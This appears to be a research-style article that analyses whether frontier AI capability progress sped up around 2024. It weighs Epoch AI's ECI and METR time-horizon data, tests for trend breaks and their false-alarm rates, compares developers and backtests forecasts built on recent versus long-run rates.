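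Epoch AI warns that the test on WeirdML V2 had little statistical power, so it might have missed a real break. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models. If frontier models appear at a steady pace, halving the length of the record makes the standard error of its slope about 2.8 times as large. A break is hard to find when the speed before reasoning models is so uncertain. The result is therefore weak evidence that progress on WeirdML V2 stayed steady, and even weaker evidence against the acceleration on the other measures.

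### Why the dates and sizes differ

In several analyses, progress got faster around 2024, but the estimated date and size of the speedup differ. The table includes a fit by Ho and colleagues on their own version of the ability scale.

| Analysis | Speed before | Speed after | Ratio | Date of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, late 2025, ECI | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 | April 2024 |
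| Epoch AI, late 2025, time horizon | | | 1.4 | October 2024 |
| Ho and colleagues | 0.35 units a year | 0.69 units a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026, ECI | 6 points a year (non-reasoning models) | 14 points a year (reasoning models) | 2.3 | September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out |

For the late 2025 estimate, Epoch AI took the 17 models that had raised the ECI frontier since December 2021 and fitted two straight lines that had to meet. A program tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point and kept the one with the smallest total squared error, which was 8 April 2024. That date is less precise than it looks. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data, 90% of the dates fell between March 2023 and August 2024, and 90% of the ratios between the two slopes fell between 1.3 and 3.1.

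The bend passed reasonable tests. Epoch AI used two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, which favour a close fit and penalise each estimated number. The bend scored better than a single line in 90% of the resampled datasets on AIC and in about 80% on BIC, which is stricter. Both criteria probably overstate the evidence a little, because they count the break date as one extra number even though the program searched thousands of dates for it. Epoch AI didn't compare the bend with a smooth curve until its April study. When it announced the result, it also warned that scores from before 2023, on which the old speed partly depends, were highly uncertain.

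The September 2026 estimate compares two kinds of model rather than two periods. Epoch AI fitted one line to 13 record-setting reasoning models and another to ten record-setting models of the older kind, and the two groups overlap for several months. The lines don't have to meet, so there can be a jump between them. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, which is about nine months of progress at the older models' speed.

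This jump explains most of the disagreement about the date. A fit made of two connected lines can't include a jump, so the steeper line has to start early to reach the higher level on time. Extended backwards, the reasoning models' line crosses the other in February 2024, which is close to the April estimate and seven months before any reasoning model existed. April 2024 may therefore be just where the lines have to meet, even if nothing in particular happened then.

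Part of the bend in the scores also comes from models without reasoning, which began improving again after almost a year of little progress. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus, the next model to beat it, scored 126.5 almost a year later. Over the following year, models without reasoning gained another 11 points, so their average of 6 points a year describes neither the flat year nor the fast one. The flat year may be partly a measurement error, since the range for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

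METR's record begins with GPT-2 in 2019, whereas Epoch AI's ECI data began in December 2021, so the two estimates from late 2025 compare the new speed with different earlier periods. That alone could produce different ratios. The 40% for the time horizon and the 85% for the ECI therefore don't contradict each other, especially with such wide ranges.

### Where the window starts

METR's figures depend heavily on the period to which the trend line is fitted, and progress looks faster with each later start. METR's January 2026 update gives doubling times of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The new tasks aren't the reason, because the old tasks show the same pattern, with doubling times of 196, 165 and 109 days.

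A trend line that starts in 2024 leaves out the flat stretch in 2023. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version, so the time horizon was as flat that year as the ECI. Starting the line just after a flat stretch makes it steeper, and anyone who chose the starting point for that reason has searched for a break date without saying so.

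There can be better reasons for starting a trend line late. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) plans around the four-month doubling time in METR's data from 2024 onwards, because it is hard to time people accurately on the very short tasks that earlier models could do. This reason is about data quality, so it would apply whether the recent trend was fast or slow.

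Estimates from short windows are also unstable. The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) gave a doubling time of 104 days for 2024 models, and a revision later in 2025 gave 143 days. The estimate for the whole period barely changed, from 212 days to 207.

### How often companies release models

More frequent releases can make progress look faster without any change in the underlying technology. Suppose the best models inside companies improve steadily by 14 ECI points a year. If a new frontier model is released every six months, the best public model is on average three months out of date, or 3.5 points behind. If one is released every two months, the best public model is on average only 1.2 points behind. Switching from the slower schedule to the faster one therefore raises the average public frontier by 2.3 points, and a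 line fitted across the switch will be too steep.

Record-setting models did start to come out more often. GPT-4 held the record for nearly a year, while the 13 record-setting reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026 came out about 53 days apart. Some of these were minor variants, such as o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, which each raised the record by less than half a point. Epoch AI's April study therefore included one version that connected the records with sloping lines and another that left out minor variants. The acceleration appeared in both, so the release schedule can't account for all of it.

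### False alarms

It is hard to judge a detection method on real data because nobody knows for certain when the speed changed. Ho and colleagues therefore used simulated data. In a typical run they simulated 600 models spread over ten years, with ability rising steadily until the start of 2027 and twice as fast after that. They gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of 30 simulated benchmarks. Then they estimated the abilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one bend to the frontier and raised an alarm if the slope after the bend exceeded the slope before it by a set factor.

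With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half to four times the normal level made detection take 4.1 times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

Two to three months is much shorter than the six to 14 months in the worked example above, for two reasons. First, the invented world has about five new models a month, all near the trend, while the real frontier gets a new model about every two months. Second, the alarm goes off easily. When Ho and colleagues ran it on data with no acceleration, it still went off 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed.

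On its own, an alarm like this is weak evidence that progress has accelerated. If an observer starts with a 20% probability of acceleration, and the method never misses a real case but gives a false alarm 38% of the time, an alarm raises that probability to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.38), or about 40%. A second alarm from independent data would raise it to 63%. The ECI and METR's time horizon come from many of the same models and both depend heavily on software tasks, so alarms on both would raise it less. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method only to flag cases for further investigation.

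The test could also have missed the one speed-up that researchers now largely accept. On real scores, the speed after the bend was 1.95 times the speed before, just under the threshold of two that Ho and colleagues had set. A lower threshold would have caught it but produced more false alarms. Repeating the test after every release also produces more false alarms, because each repetition is another chance for noise to exceed the threshold. Ho and colleagues suggest borrowing from sequential testing, a branch of statistics that allows for repeated tests as data accumulate.

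### How long it took to establish the 2024 change

METR was the first to raise the possibility, in its March 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper came out 11 months after the April 2024 bend and six months after the first reasoning models. In it, METR noted that the trend since 2024 might be faster but called the gap "difficult to distinguish from noise". METR had only six models to go on and recommended that future work formally test for a change of slope. According to its announcement of the paper, fitting a line only to data from 2024 and 2025 brought the forecast for month-long tasks forward by about two and a half years.

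OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, strengthened the case for a faster trend. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a model so far above the long-run trend would appear by chance only six times in a thousand. But this tested how far one model was above the trend, which doesn't establish that the slope has changed. With seven models since 2024, they still had low confidence in the faster trend. The NeurIPS 2025 version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* kept the wording that the trend "may have accelerated since 2024".

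Epoch AI published its estimate of the bend in late 2025, about 20 months after the date it estimated for the bend and 15 months after the first reasoning models. In January 2026, Cotra still saw "ambiguity" about whether the recent doubling time was really shorter. METR published its revision at the end of that month, and Epoch AI published its comparison of eight curves in April.

Detecting the change therefore took 15 to 20 months if Epoch AI's first finding was enough to establish it, and 19 to 24 months if the April study was needed. In the meantime, the time horizon on METR's original test grew from 22 minutes for o1-preview, in September 2024, to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The change of speed gave little early warning of the models released in that period, because most of them had to come out before anyone could confirm the change.

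Part of the delay won't recur. METR's scale wasn't public until March 2025, so for most of the first year outsiders had no long record of time horizons to check for a break. Now that both scales exist and researchers update them regularly, the worked example suggests a lag of six to 14 months for a change as large as that of 2024, and longer for a smaller one. Saturation could lengthen the lag again. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) describes even the enlarged task set as nearly saturated, only weeks after the set was released.

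The ECI has more room for higher scores, but a single model's score on it is also weak evidence about speed. For the start of October 2026, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models predicted a frontier score of 166.4, with a 90% range of 163 to 172. A new record anywhere in that range, which spans eight months of progress, would have been compatible with an unchanged speed.

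## Do independent AI systems speed up together, and for the same reason?

One company's record on the ECI may just be a lucky release. If several companies beat their own trends in the same few months, luck is a less likely explanation. Suppose each of five developers has a 5% chance of seeming to speed up when nothing has changed. The chance that three or more seem to speed up together is about 1 in 860 if their results are independent, but 5% if their results always move together.

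### What agreement is worth

Real developers are somewhere between these two cases. To be fully independent, they would have to avoid copying one another, use different training methods and data, and have different evaluators score their models on different tests. None of these conditions holds well. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) counts only five companies that have been able to afford a cutting-edge model. It also traces the industry's pace to resources they all drew on, such as a vast stock of digital text and a chip industry that could quickly switch from video games to AI. The world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

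Statisticians have a formula for how much evidence is left when results overlap:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of developers and ρ is the correlation between any two developers' results, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The formula gives the number of independent results whose average would be as precise as the average of the n correlated ones. Five developers with a correlation of 0.7 count as 5 / 3.8, or about 1.3, independent developers.

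Suppose each of the five developers seems to have sped up by 1.5 standard errors, which is weak evidence on its own. If the five estimates were independent, their average would be 1.5 × √5 = 3.4 standard errors above zero, which is strong evidence. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.7, the five count as only 1.3 independent developers, and the average is 1.5 × √1.3 = 1.7 standard errors above zero. Adding developers hardly helps, because ten count as 1.4 and no number can count as more than 1 / 0.7 = 1.43.

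To establish from several AI systems that progress really sped up, the measurement errors have to be independent, because one faulty test can mislead everybody who uses it. A training method that every company has adopted doesn't weaken this evidence, since the improvement is real. But a shared cause does matter for forecasting, because the accelerations may all end when it stops producing gains.

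### Many results from few sources

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones and ended up auditing whether the public evidence could support such forecasts. The audit covers 62 AI systems and 144 dated events up to 12 August 2026, including releases, test results and corrections. Of the 71 events that are quantitative findings, 52 come from METR's time horizon test and six come from peer-reviewed publications.

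Costa measures this concentration with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. The index is the sum of the squares of each source's share of the findings. METR's share of 73% contributes 0.536 to a total of 0.542. Dividing 1 by that total gives 1.85, so the 71 findings, which come from 16 sources, are as concentrated as if they came from 1.85 sources that contributed equally.

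This number measures how concentrated the results are by source, not how correlated their errors are. It would be the right effective sample size only if METR's 52 results all shared the same error and the other sources shared none. It also depends on how the collection was assembled. Costa chose systems partly to compare training compute with time horizons, which raises METR's share, and warns that the percentages describe only this audit. A collection built around the ECI's many benchmarks would look less concentrated.

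The gaps in the record may be more serious. The 26 systems METR measured are all closed models, which only their developers can run. None of the 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, has a time horizon in the audit, so the time horizon can't show whether their developers sped up too. Training compute estimates cover all 35 open-weight models but only eight of the 27 closed ones. Only seven systems have both a time horizon and a compute estimate, which is very little data for testing whether more computing power caused an acceleration.

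METR's switch to a new version of its test in January 2026 shows how measurements of different developers can share an error. Costa compared seven models on both versions and found that one doubling on the old test corresponds to 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Comparing old speeds with new ones would therefore make every developer appear to speed up by about a fifth because of the test alone. Adding more developers to the comparison wouldn't reveal the mistake. METR would have to run about 31 models on both versions to detect a 10% distortion reliably.

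The ECI uses different tests, so it should be a separate check unless the move to harder, multi-step tasks changed the slope of both trends in 2024. In that case, their agreement counts as only one observation. WeirdML V2, a single benchmark that didn't go through such a change, has a straight trend. This fits the explanation, but it is weak support because the benchmark's record is short.

Comparing models released close together is a better way to check the explanation, because the tests had little time to change between releases. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024 and R1, which adds reasoning training to the same base model, 25 days later. Epoch AI scores them at 133.1 and 139.7 on the ECI. The 6.6-point gap equals nearly six months of progress at the frontier's recent speed. Tests that favour reasoning may have made the gap look larger, but a gradual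 change in the tests is unlikely to have created it.

### Two companies, two dates

In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, looked at the companies one at a time. nostalgebraist thinks the industry's acceleration in 2024 was OpenAI's. OpenAI sped up, overtook its rivals and then set most of the records, so for a while its trend and the industry's were almost the same. Anthropic's speed also roughly doubled, but in late 2025 rather than 2024. This is visible in the public ECI even without unreleased models.

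Many people attribute Anthropic's break to coding agents, AI systems that write and run software and now help build new models. But nostalgebraist points out that nobody explained the 2024 break this way, because agents were not good enough then. Each company doubled its speed once, and the frontier did not become four times as fast. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that both breaks may have the same cause, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later.

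The model scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 allow a rough check. Each speed in the table is the difference between two models' scores divided by the time between their releases.

| Developer | From | To | ECI points a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, July 2023 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 12 |
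| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 6 |

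The table supports nostalgebraist's claim that the acceleration was OpenAI's. OpenAI's speed rose sharply in 2024 while Anthropic's did not, and OpenAI made ten of the 13 record-setting reasoning models. The industry's slow speed before 2024 was also largely OpenAI's. During the flat year after GPT-4, Anthropic was improving by 12 points a year and catching up. However, OpenAI's eightfold increase is exaggerated because the record starts just after the large leap to GPT-4. Including earlier models would raise OpenAI's speed before 2024.

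In late 2025, the three companies did not speed up together. OpenAI's standard models gained 11.5 points a year from o1 to GPT-5 and 12 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. Google DeepMind slowed down, but its figure probably understates its progress because the last model in its row is from the smaller Flash series.

The table gives less support to the idea that Anthropic adopted reasoning training late. Four developers' scores jumped when they released their first strong reasoning models, all within seven months.

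| Developer | Best earlier model without reasoning | Reasoning model | Days between | Gain in ECI points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 37 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 25 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 125 | 7.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 54 | 8.8 |

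These similar gains are the clearest sign of a shared cause. They also indicate that reasoning arrived at Anthropic in February 2025, only five months after OpenAI. Anthropic would have gained about four of its 7.5 points in those four months anyway, and it progressed more slowly over the next seven months than before. If reinforcement learning caused the break in late 2025, the cause must have been a later increase in its scale rather than its first use.

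That is possible, and nostalgebraist does refer to large-scale training. Outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic doesn't publish how much computing power it uses for reinforcement learning. METR could, because Anthropic gave it internal data that included measures of reinforcement learning and of the compute used in each area of training, according to METR's November 2026 report (which appears in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*). METR still attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

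Earlier estimates of how much AI helps researchers give nostalgebraist some support. *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic. If both companies were getting the same help, that help doesn't easily explain why only one of them sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also thought that AI was making researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. Both assessments came before METR's investigation, and Anthropic may have started using better models internally since then.

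The size of Anthropic's break is also uncertain. The estimate of 22 points a year has a range of about 17 to 28 if the errors in the two scores are independent. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models and found that it also fits a different description quite well, in which scores jumped when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. The unreleased models rule out a jump without faster growth afterwards.

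The public scores are compatible with this reading. Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.8 points although it came out only 12 days later. Anthropic's Opus models alone gained 14 points a year from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 and 18 a year from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5, a speed-up of about 1.3 times rather than a doubling. Forecasts depend on whether gains come from a larger model or a faster rate of improvement, because a larger model raises scores once, while a faster rate keeps raising them.

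A company that is catching up can also make a whole industry appear to accelerate temporarily. Todd describes this in the revenue of AI companies, where growth seemed to be speeding up because of Anthropic. Now that Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI, its growth might slow to the industry's rate. Something similar happened to the ECI frontier in 2024, when OpenAI's scores began to climb steeply and the frontier did too.

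### Can reinforcement learning keep up the pace?

If reasoning training sped up several companies at about the same time, its limits could also slow them down together. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of training compute, which a company can multiply quickly by moving computing power from other work. That stops being possible once the share is large, which is a reason to expect a slowdown.

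Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute and grows tenfold every six months, while total training compute doubles every six months. Reinforcement learning's share would be 5% after six months, 25% after a year, and 100% about five months later. After that, it could grow only as fast as the total, or fourfold a year instead of a hundredfold. If every tenfold increase adds the same number of points, the yearly gain from reinforcement learning would fall by 70%.

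Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic warned in early 2025 that they could keep scaling reinforcement learning at their current rate for only one or two years. They would then reach the limits of their computing infrastructure, sometime between early 2026 and early 2027. The essay *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. *AI in 2025* also expects further reinforcement learning to help less than it did in 2025, because it is inefficient. It adds that companies couldn't yet compensate with much larger base models, because most of the chips used to serve models to users were too small for models that size.

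Reasoning models also use more inference compute, the computing power used to answer questions after training. Longer reasoning was at first another cheap way to improve scores, when answers were short, but the company pays for it again with every answer. If each tenfold increase in reasoning adds the same number of points, an answer that cost one cent costs ten cents after the first increase and a dollar after the second.

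This source of gains doesn't seem to be exhausted yet. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that spend more computing power on each answer, and their lead over the standard versions has grown. In Epoch AI's data, the lead was only 0.3 points for GPT-5 Pro, but 1.8 for GPT-5.2 Pro, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 3.0 for GPT-5.5 Pro. These leads are no larger than the errors in the scores, so the increase may be partly noise. If the increase is real, it accounts for about a quarter of the rise in OpenAI's best score between October 2025 and April 2026.

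Reasoning training is the supposed common cause of the speedup, but its effect has been measured well only at OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* tried to estimate how much extra training compute a model without reasoning would have needed to perform as well as one with it. There were too few data points for the Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok models and no compute estimates for Google's Gemini, and Epoch AI could make only a tentative estimate for Anthropic.

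The main reply to the case for a slowdown is that the speed-up needed so little compute. *METR Time Horizons* makes this point while still expecting slower progress. Over two years, tenfold growth a year multiplies time horizons by 100, while threefold growth multiplies them by nine. The faster rate therefore makes horizons roughly ten times longer, a gain that would have taken about two years at the old speed. Companies got this gain at almost no extra cost, since their spending on compute grew no faster than before, and they keep it even if progress slows again. If one method could do this with so little compute, another might follow before the first is exhausted.

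There are signs of a second method, or at least a second source of gains. One is the large improvement after GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's perplexity graph, which covers only the first stage of training. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic published similar curves in December. An unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 improved sharply on the same kind of measure. That improvement came too late to explain a break a year earlier, but it means that Anthropic doesn't depend on reinforcement learning alone.

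These gains also don't seem to require enormous training runs. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations each, and often with far less. Some of these models advanced the frontier. Progress of this kind can continue for a time even when computing power is short, but it depends on new ideas, and nobody can predict from a trend line how many more will be found.

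No slowdown had appeared in the public ECI by the autumn of 2026. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at 162.0 on the day Claude Fable 5 came out, and the model scored 162.5. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in the autumn, also close to the line. The predicted period runs through 2027, so the forecast hasn't failed yet. If gains from the first stage of training are now replacing those from reinforcement learning, the latter could slow down as predicted while the frontier keeps rising at the same speed.

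## Do forecasts that use the recent speed beat those that do not?

So far, ECI forecasts that extend the last year's rate of progress have been slightly more accurate on average than those that extend the long-run rate. The recent rate gave more accurate forecasts from mid-2025 to mid-2026, when the speed was fairly steady. Both methods had large errors when reasoning models arrived in 2024.

### How the methods compare since 2024

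Researchers usually check a forecasting method with a backtest. They make the forecast that the method would have given at a past date and compare it with what happened. Because some things are easy to forecast, they also compare the method with a simpler one, called a baseline. The simplest baseline here uses only the capability level and assumes that the frontier stays where it is. A better one adds the long-run rate of progress. If the recent speed carries extra information, a forecast that uses it should beat both baselines.

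The table shows the results of this test on the ECI at six-month intervals, using the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. The recent rate is the rise in the record score over the previous 12 months. The long-run rate is the average rise since GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from March 2022. Its score of 118.6 comes from the older data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

| Date of forecast | No change | Long-run rate | Recent rate | Actual record six months later |
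| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 2024 | 126.2 | 128.3 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| 1 July 2024 | 130.0 | 132.5 | 131.9 | 142.7 |
| 1 January 2025 | 142.7 | 147.0 | 150.9 | 147.5 |
| 1 July 2025 | 147.5 | 151.9 | 156.3 | 155.1 |
| 1 January 2026 | 155.1 | 159.9 | 161.3 | 162.5 |
| Average error | 7.3 | 3.6 | 3.3 | |

On 1 July 2025, for example, the record was 147.5, up 17.5 points in a year. At that rate, it would reach 156.3 six months later. At the long-run rate of 8.8 points a year, it would reach 151.9. The actual record on 1 January 2026 was 155.1, much closer to the forecast from the recent rate.

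Beating the no-change forecast is easy because the frontier can only rise, so the comparison that matters is between the two rates. The recent rate gives the more accurate forecast in three of five cases, and its average error is 0.3 points lower. That difference is only about a third of its standard error, so these five forecasts can't establish which rate is better.

The long-run rate does fairly well partly because it also changes. It rose from 4.2 points a year at the start of 2024 to 9.6 at the start of 2026, as the faster years entered the average. A forecast that used a rate fixed in early 2024 would have done worse.

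The result also depends on the length of the window used to measure recent speed. Shortening it from 12 months to six raises the average error to 4.7 points, which is worse than using the long-run rate. A shorter window picks up real changes sooner, but it is also more easily distorted by a release that scores well by chance. Averaging the forecasts from the long-run rate and the 12-month rate gives an error of 3.1 points, slightly better than either alone.

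The recent rate has a somewhat larger advantage in longer-range forecasts. For year-ahead forecasts made on the first four dates in the table, the average error is 7.3 points with the recent rate and 8.7 with the long-run rate. The two forecasts made in 2024 account for most of the error in both cases.

### What goes wrong at a trend break

The record score rose by 3.8 points in the 12 months before 1 July 2024, with no sign of a coming jump. It then rose by 12.7 points in the next six months, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1. Forecasts using the recent rate were slightly less accurate here than those using the long-run rate, because the recent rate mostly covered the flat period after GPT-4.

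Ho and colleagues ran a similar test on their own version of the scale. They extended the trend as of the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the next year's models. They chose that date as a near-worst case for the method, because every later model that advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

A rougher calculation from their published scores suggests a larger miss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability score of 1.81 in June 2024. They estimate that the frontier was advancing by 0.35 units a year before the break. At that speed, it would have reached 2.21 by August 2025, when GPT-5 came out and scored 2.65. The difference is about ten months of progress at the average speed of 0.55 units a year.

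A trend break can also make later forecasts less accurate. By 1 January 2025, the rate over the previous 12 months had jumped to 16.5 points a year, which implied a record of 150.9 by July. The record reached 147.5. Part of the rise in late 2024 was a one-off jump from the switch to reasoning models, and using the 12-month rate meant assuming that pace would last. The jump had less effect on the long-run rate, which gave a forecast that was off by half a point.

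So the recent rate was too low before the break and too high just after it.

### An accurate forecast for June 2026

A hand-picked example can make the recent rate look far better than this. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, the frontier rose from 136.64 to 155.07, or 14.8 points a year. Extending that line to 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 came out, gives 162.4, and the model scored 162.5. Using the old speed of about 8 points a year gives only 159.0.

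An error of only 0.1 points takes some luck, because models scatter around the trend by about one or two points. Starting the line at o1 instead of o1-mini gives a forecast of 161.3, and ending it at Gemini 3 Pro, three weeks before GPT-5.2 Pro, gives 160.8. Both forecasts miss by one or two points, though they are still closer than 159.0.

Claude Fable 5's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range from Epoch AI of 159.3 to 165.8. The forecast from the old speed is just below that range, so this one result favours the faster rate but only narrowly rules out the slower one.

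### Scores that change afterwards

This backtest also uses scores that nobody had in December 2025. Epoch AI estimates all the models' abilities together, so new models and new benchmark results can change an old model's score even when nobody has retested it.

Epoch AI's score for GPT-5.2, the standard version of the December 2025 model, has risen twice. Around the end of 2025 it was 152.0, behind Gemini 3 Pro's 154.0. By September 2026 it was 153.3, slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2*, with scores from November 2026, lists it at 155, two points ahead.

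Revisions like these can make a forecasting method look more accurate than it is. Suppose the scores of models from late 2025 rise once results from later models on hard benchmarks are added. A backtest on the revised scores then starts from a higher frontier and a steeper slope than anyone could see at the time. It uses some information from 2026 to make a forecast that is supposed to use only what was known in 2025.

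A fairer version uses the older data, in which the record was Gemini 3 Pro's 154.0 because GPT-5.2 Pro wasn't listed yet. A line from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro also rises by 14.8 points a year and predicts 162.2 for 9 June 2026. A line fitted to all eight record-setting reasoning models, which depends less on the choice of endpoints, predicts 161.1. A rise of 8 points a year from Gemini 3 Pro's score gives 158.4.

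The forecasts also need to be compared with the score that people saw at the time. ProPakistani reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had set a record with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. Against that score, the fitted line was almost exactly right, the line between endpoints was about a point too high, and the slow forecast was between two and three points too low. The forecasts that used the recent rate were still more accurate, though by a smaller margin than on the revised scores.

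This check isn't possible for 2024 forecasts, because the ECI dates only from late 2025. Every ECI backtest for earlier years has to use scores that Epoch AI calculated afterwards, including Epoch AI's own April 2026 study, which took its scores from its data archive.

### Claude Fable 5.2

The newest models are a harder test because they came out after Epoch AI had published its trend line. For early November 2026, the line predicted a record of about 168, with a 90% range from 164 to 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives a slightly later figure of 173.4. It lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon second, with 169.8, which is much closer to the line's prediction.

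The forecast based on the recent speed was more than five points too low. Adding the old speed of 8 points a year to Claude Fable 5's record from June would have given a forecast about eight points too low, so using the recent speed reduced the error by only about a quarter. About one point of the error may come from changes in the scale, because GPT-5.2 and three other models from late 2025 scored on average a point higher in November than in September.

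Bogaart and colleagues describe the score as above the trend for reasoning models that came before GPT-6 Astra, which leaves open whether a new trend has begun. Even if the speed had not changed, a score at the top of a 90% range should turn up about one time in 20.

Forecasters now face the same choice as in January 2025. Epoch AI's line, if it continues, reaches about 182 in November 2027. Adding the line's 14 points a year to the current record gives 187. The record has risen by about 22 points over the last 12 months, and another rise of that size gives 195. The lowest and highest forecasts differ by about 11 months of progress at the speed of Epoch AI's line.

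### The two trends METR published in 2025

METR's time horizon offers a cleaner test in one respect, because METR published both a long-run and a recent rate before the outcomes were known. The first version of its March 2025 paper gave doubling times of 212 days for the period since 2019 and 104 days for 2024 models. The table extends both trends from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of one hour in February 2025.

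| Model | Forecast at 212 days | Forecast at 104 days | METR's measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 6.2 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.9 hours | 16 hours | at least 16 hours |

The first measurement comes from METR's original test and the others from the enlarged one. Globaia, a website that charts the data, puts the time horizon at roughly 17 hours in April 2026.

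This is the best result for the recent rate in the record. Its forecasts were never off by more than about 0.4 doublings, while those from the seven-month trend were one doubling too low in November and about two too low by the following spring. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, so the seven-month trend's forecast of 3.1 hours is too low even after allowing for measurement error.

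The accuracy of the forecasts that used the recent speed was also partly luck. METR later revised the faster doubling time to 143 days, which changes the forecasts in the table to 3.8, 5.3 and 7.5 hours. These are still better than the long-run forecasts, but the last two are less than half the measured values. The revised estimate used more data, yet it would have predicted 2026 less well than the original. Progress may have sped up again after the revision, or the test's new tasks may have raised the later scores.

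The three results aren't independent either, since all the models come from Anthropic. The answer also depends on the success threshold. Todd found that Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above METR's trend line at 50% success but on it, or slightly below, at 80%. These are forecasts of test scores, and Naam's data from OpenAI suggest that the same trends overestimated the length of real tasks.

### What forecasters predicted

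Human forecasters, unlike a trend line, can decide how far to trust a recent change. Cotra made such a judgement in predicting 24 hours for the end of 2026, a little above the long-run trend.

Growth from five hours in mid-January to 24 hours at the end of December requires 2.3 doublings, or one about every five months. At that rate, the frontier would have reached 12 hours in late July, but Claude Opus 4.6, which reached that level, came out in early February. Even Cotra's optimistic scenario, 40 hours by the end of December, put the frontier at 12 hours only in June.

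However, one model is weak evidence for choosing between rates. METR's January 2026 update gives three doubling times, for trends starting in 2019, 2023 and 2024. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.5 at these rates gives similar predictions for February and very different ones for December.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
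| 2019 | 196 days | 6.9 hours | 22 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7.8 hours | 45 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 9.4 hours | 122 hours |

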